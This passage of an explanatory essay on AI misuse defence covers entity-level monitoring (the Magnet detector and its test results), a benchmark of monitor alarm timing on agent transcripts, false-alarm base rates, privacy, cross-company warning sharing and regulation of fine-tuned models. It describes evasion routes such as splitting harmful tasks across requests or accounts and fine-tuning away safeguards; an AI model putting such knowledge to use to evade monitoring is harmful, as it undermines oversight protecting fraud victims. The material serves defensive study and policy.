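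Makers can also train a model to resist tampering, but enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so this training can at best make safeguards harder to remove. Makers can release a model in stages too, offering it first through their own service so they can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. In the phishing campaign, a trial period might show how often people try to use the model for fraud, but it would not stop the hobbyist once the weights were public.

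### Watching users over time

Most monitoring covers one request or one conversation. Entity-level monitoring tracks what a user or organisation obtains across conversations. This suits the fraudster's case, where no single translation is suspicious but 400 translations in the names of 30 companies would be.

Isak and Dressman built a detector of this kind, called Magnet. Experts first list the components that a particular kind of attack needs. After each conversation, a language model reads the AI system's answers and marks any listed components they contained. Magnet keeps these marks on the user's record and raises an alarm once the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one attack. It ignores the user's stated purpose, because people can lie about this more easily than they can hide what they received.

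Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, half of them attacks. One judged each conversation separately. The other picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged those together. The counts in the table follow from the percentages they report:

| Detector | Attacks detected (of 168) | False alarms (of 168) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
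| Each conversation separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 | 84.0% |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Looking across conversations raised the number of detected attacks by more than 45. Magnet's design mattered much less, since Magnet found only five more attacks than the detector that used 20 messages. That difference is too small to show that either detector is better.

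Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, phishing and a simple incendiary weapon. Magnet also relies on each person having one user ID. In the phishing campaign, the fraudster has one account with the chatbot and another with the writing app, and uses the hobbyist's copy on his own computer, so the chatbot's maker might never see enough components to raise an alarm. Brown and colleagues also found that a user's history improves detection but that false alarms remain a problem.

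A detector also has to raise the alarm at the right time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. They counted an alarm as well timed if it came between when the agent first committed to something harmful and when it carried out the harmful goal. They allowed each monitor false alarms on at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

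When a user split a harmful task into smaller requests, most set-ups raised an alarm at some point in 78 to 96 percent of the harmful transcripts. But even the monitors that judged the agent's actions, which were among the best at timing, raised their first alarm inside the window in only 33 to 50 percent. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

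An early alarm can be useful. A phishing victim would be glad if the agent tool's maker had become suspicious before any message went out. But honest users take many of the same preparatory steps, so a company that acts on early alarms will interrupt more honest users. When Pramod and colleagues counted alarms up to four messages early as well timed, the share of well-timed alarms rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five set-ups they examined.

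The monitors also had trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it had originally begun to help. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies. That is a mistake if the monitor is meant to stop the agent from doing harm, but it may be useful for detecting a dangerous user, who could take the refused request to another company.

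The benchmark has weaknesses of its own. A single language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions, and other models labelled where the harm began. Each transcript covers only one run of an agent, so the benchmark can't measure how well a monitor follows a person across several weeks or products.

### Ten offenders among a million users

Half the scenarios in Isak and Dressman's test were attacks. Attacks are rare on a real service, so even a good detector is much less useful there than its test results suggest.

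Suppose a service has a million users, ten of them fraudsters, and a detector correctly classifies 99 percent of each group. It will probably flag all ten fraudsters, but also about 10,000 honest users, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. At ten minutes per alarm, an employee would need about 1,670 hours to review them all, which is most of a working year. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only one honest user in 100,000.

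In the test, Magnet raised false alarms in 6 of 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6 percent. At that rate it would flag about 36,000 honest users on this service and seven or eight of the fraudsters. The real rate might be lower, since the test may have included harder cases than ordinary use, but a test of this size can't establish a rate low enough to be practical. Even if Magnet had raised no false alarms, a true rate of 1 percent would have been quite possible. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

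A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector, also right 99 percent of the time, examines everyone the first one flagged, about 100 honest users remain alongside the ten fraudsters. But this assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent, as the calculation for layers did. A second language model that reads the same messages may wrongly flag the same innocent people, such as a bank employee who writes customer notices. Payment records or complaints from victims would make a better second check, because they don't depend on how the messages look.

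How many false alarms a company can tolerate also depends on how it responds to alarms. Delaying 10,000 people's mass mailings by a day may be acceptable, but closing their accounts is not. If the company reported every alarm to the police, it would give them the names of about 1,000 innocent people for each fraudster. Companies should therefore match the severity of their response to the strength of the evidence. They should start with limits that are easy to reverse, and a person should review the case before deciding on a ban or police report.

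A larger share of alarms is correct when the crime is more common. If 1,000 of the million users were fraudsters, the same detector would find 990 of them and still flag about 10,000 honest people, so about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Monitoring is therefore easier to justify for ordinary fraud than for very rare crimes, unless the rare crime is so serious that a company is willing to investigate thousands of people to find one offender.

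### Privacy and shared warnings

Entity-level monitoring requires a company to keep records about everyone, including the 999,990 people who did nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism and warn that false alarms are an ethical matter as well as a technical one. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and they may stop asking for help if they think someone is keeping a file on them.

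A detector like Magnet could reduce the amount of stored text, because it needs a list of ticks rather than full conversations. But a record that a customer has obtained "two of five components of phishing" could be more damaging than the innocent letters it was based on, particularly if it leaked. A company could limit the damage by deleting ticks after a few months and letting people challenge a ban, though deletion would hide a campaign that lasts longer than the records.

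Monitoring by one company also leaves gaps that only cooperation can fill. In the phishing campaign, the companies behind the search engine, the chatbot and the agent tool each hold only part of the evidence. Isak and Dressman call for monitoring that doesn't depend on a single model provider, but they have not tested any. OpenAI used a report published by Anthropic to identify an influence operation, which shows that warnings from another company can help, though a published report may arrive long after the harm.

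Suppose two companies serve the same million people, and each wrongly flags 1 percent of honest users and detects half of the ten fraudsters, because it sees only part of what they do. If the errors are independent, the result depends on how the companies use each other's warnings:

| Rule for acting | Fraudsters caught (of 10) | Honest users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Either company's alarm is enough | 7.5 | About 19,900 |
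| Both companies must raise an alarm | 2.5 | About 100 |

Neither rule is attractive. Under the looser one, a person whom one company misjudged would lose access to both services, and with ten companies in the scheme a single mistake could shut someone out of most AI products. Under the stricter one, most of the fraudsters would escape. Companies could do better by sharing the evidence behind their alarms, since the three partial records in the phishing campaign reveal much more together. But they would have to exchange private customer data and agree on how to tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

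A reasonable compromise would be for companies to share warnings only after an employee has confirmed the misuse, and to include only what another company needs to find the account. The receiving company should treat a warning as a reason to investigate, not as proof. It would need to take the warning seriously, because ignoring specific information about a fraudster puts a company in a worse legal position than never having had it.

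That legal risk might discourage companies from joining. American banks faced a similar problem, and section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing under its rules. A similar protection for AI companies could encourage sharing, but it shouldn't excuse companies that pass on careless accusations.

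### Rules for modified models

Monitoring can't reach the hobbyist's copy, so lawmakers have to decide whom to regulate when someone modifies a model. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches for the EU and the UK: placing duties on the original maker, placing them on the people who modify models, or relying on voluntary guidance and existing tort law.

The case for duties on the original maker is partly practical. There are few such companies, and they have the money and expertise to test how people might modify a model. Many already restrict fine-tuning or leave a safety margin in their tests for later improvements, so a legal duty would mainly bring the others up to the same standard.

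But regulators would then have no direct power over a modifier who made a model dangerous. A company that wasn't allowed to train its model on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune it on that data. Makers might respond to the duties by forbidding all modifications, which would protect them from competitors as well as from misuse. They might also store customers' conversations for long periods to show that they comply. Many possible duties, such as monitoring customers' use, would be impractical for open-weight models.

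Duties on modifiers would let a regulator act against whoever increased the risk. Well-meaning developers would also know what to check, and even a simple duty to register would let regulators see who is modifying models and how. The main objection is the number of modifiers. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, reportedly held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. They also note that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would cost small firms proportionately more than large ones. Some modifiers also wouldn't know they had weakened a safeguard, or wouldn't have enough access to the model to repair it.

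Guidance is the quickest option because it needs no new legislation. It also lets governments try out a requirement before making it compulsory, and it can help courts decide what reasonable care involves. Tort law adds some pressure to follow the guidance, and it applies only when someone has been harmed, which reduces the risk of overregulation. However, busy small developers may never read the guidance, and people who remove safeguards on purpose will ignore it. Victims also often lack the information to prove that a developer was careless, and case law develops slowly.

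Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and placing duties on original makers when governments regulate foundation models. They also recommend monitoring harm from modified models before regulating modifiers. If rules for modifiers became necessary, they suggest covering only people who modify a regulated model and either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have another reason to think the risk has become unacceptable. Those people would have to register and show that the modified model was still acceptably safe or that they had dealt with the added risk.

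This test suits the hobbyist's case better than the European Commission's computing-power threshold, which he falls far below. He knew what he was doing, so the test would cover him if the original model was regulated. The test is also fair to a business that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service. Guidance to repeat the original maker's safety tests after fine-tuning could help that business.

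Enforcement is the weak point, because a hobbyist who posts under a false name won't register and a regulator may never find him. Hosting sites are easier to find and can at least remove a copy from public view, but Williams and colleagues leave regulating these sites to later research.

The case for waiting has also become weaker. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2025 that verifiable examples of harm by modifiers were surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Casper and colleagues cite evidence, some of it from 2024, that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. This is a good reason to start regulating sooner, but only for people who knowingly remove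 safeguards, and to leave the much larger number of ordinary fine-tuners to guidance.
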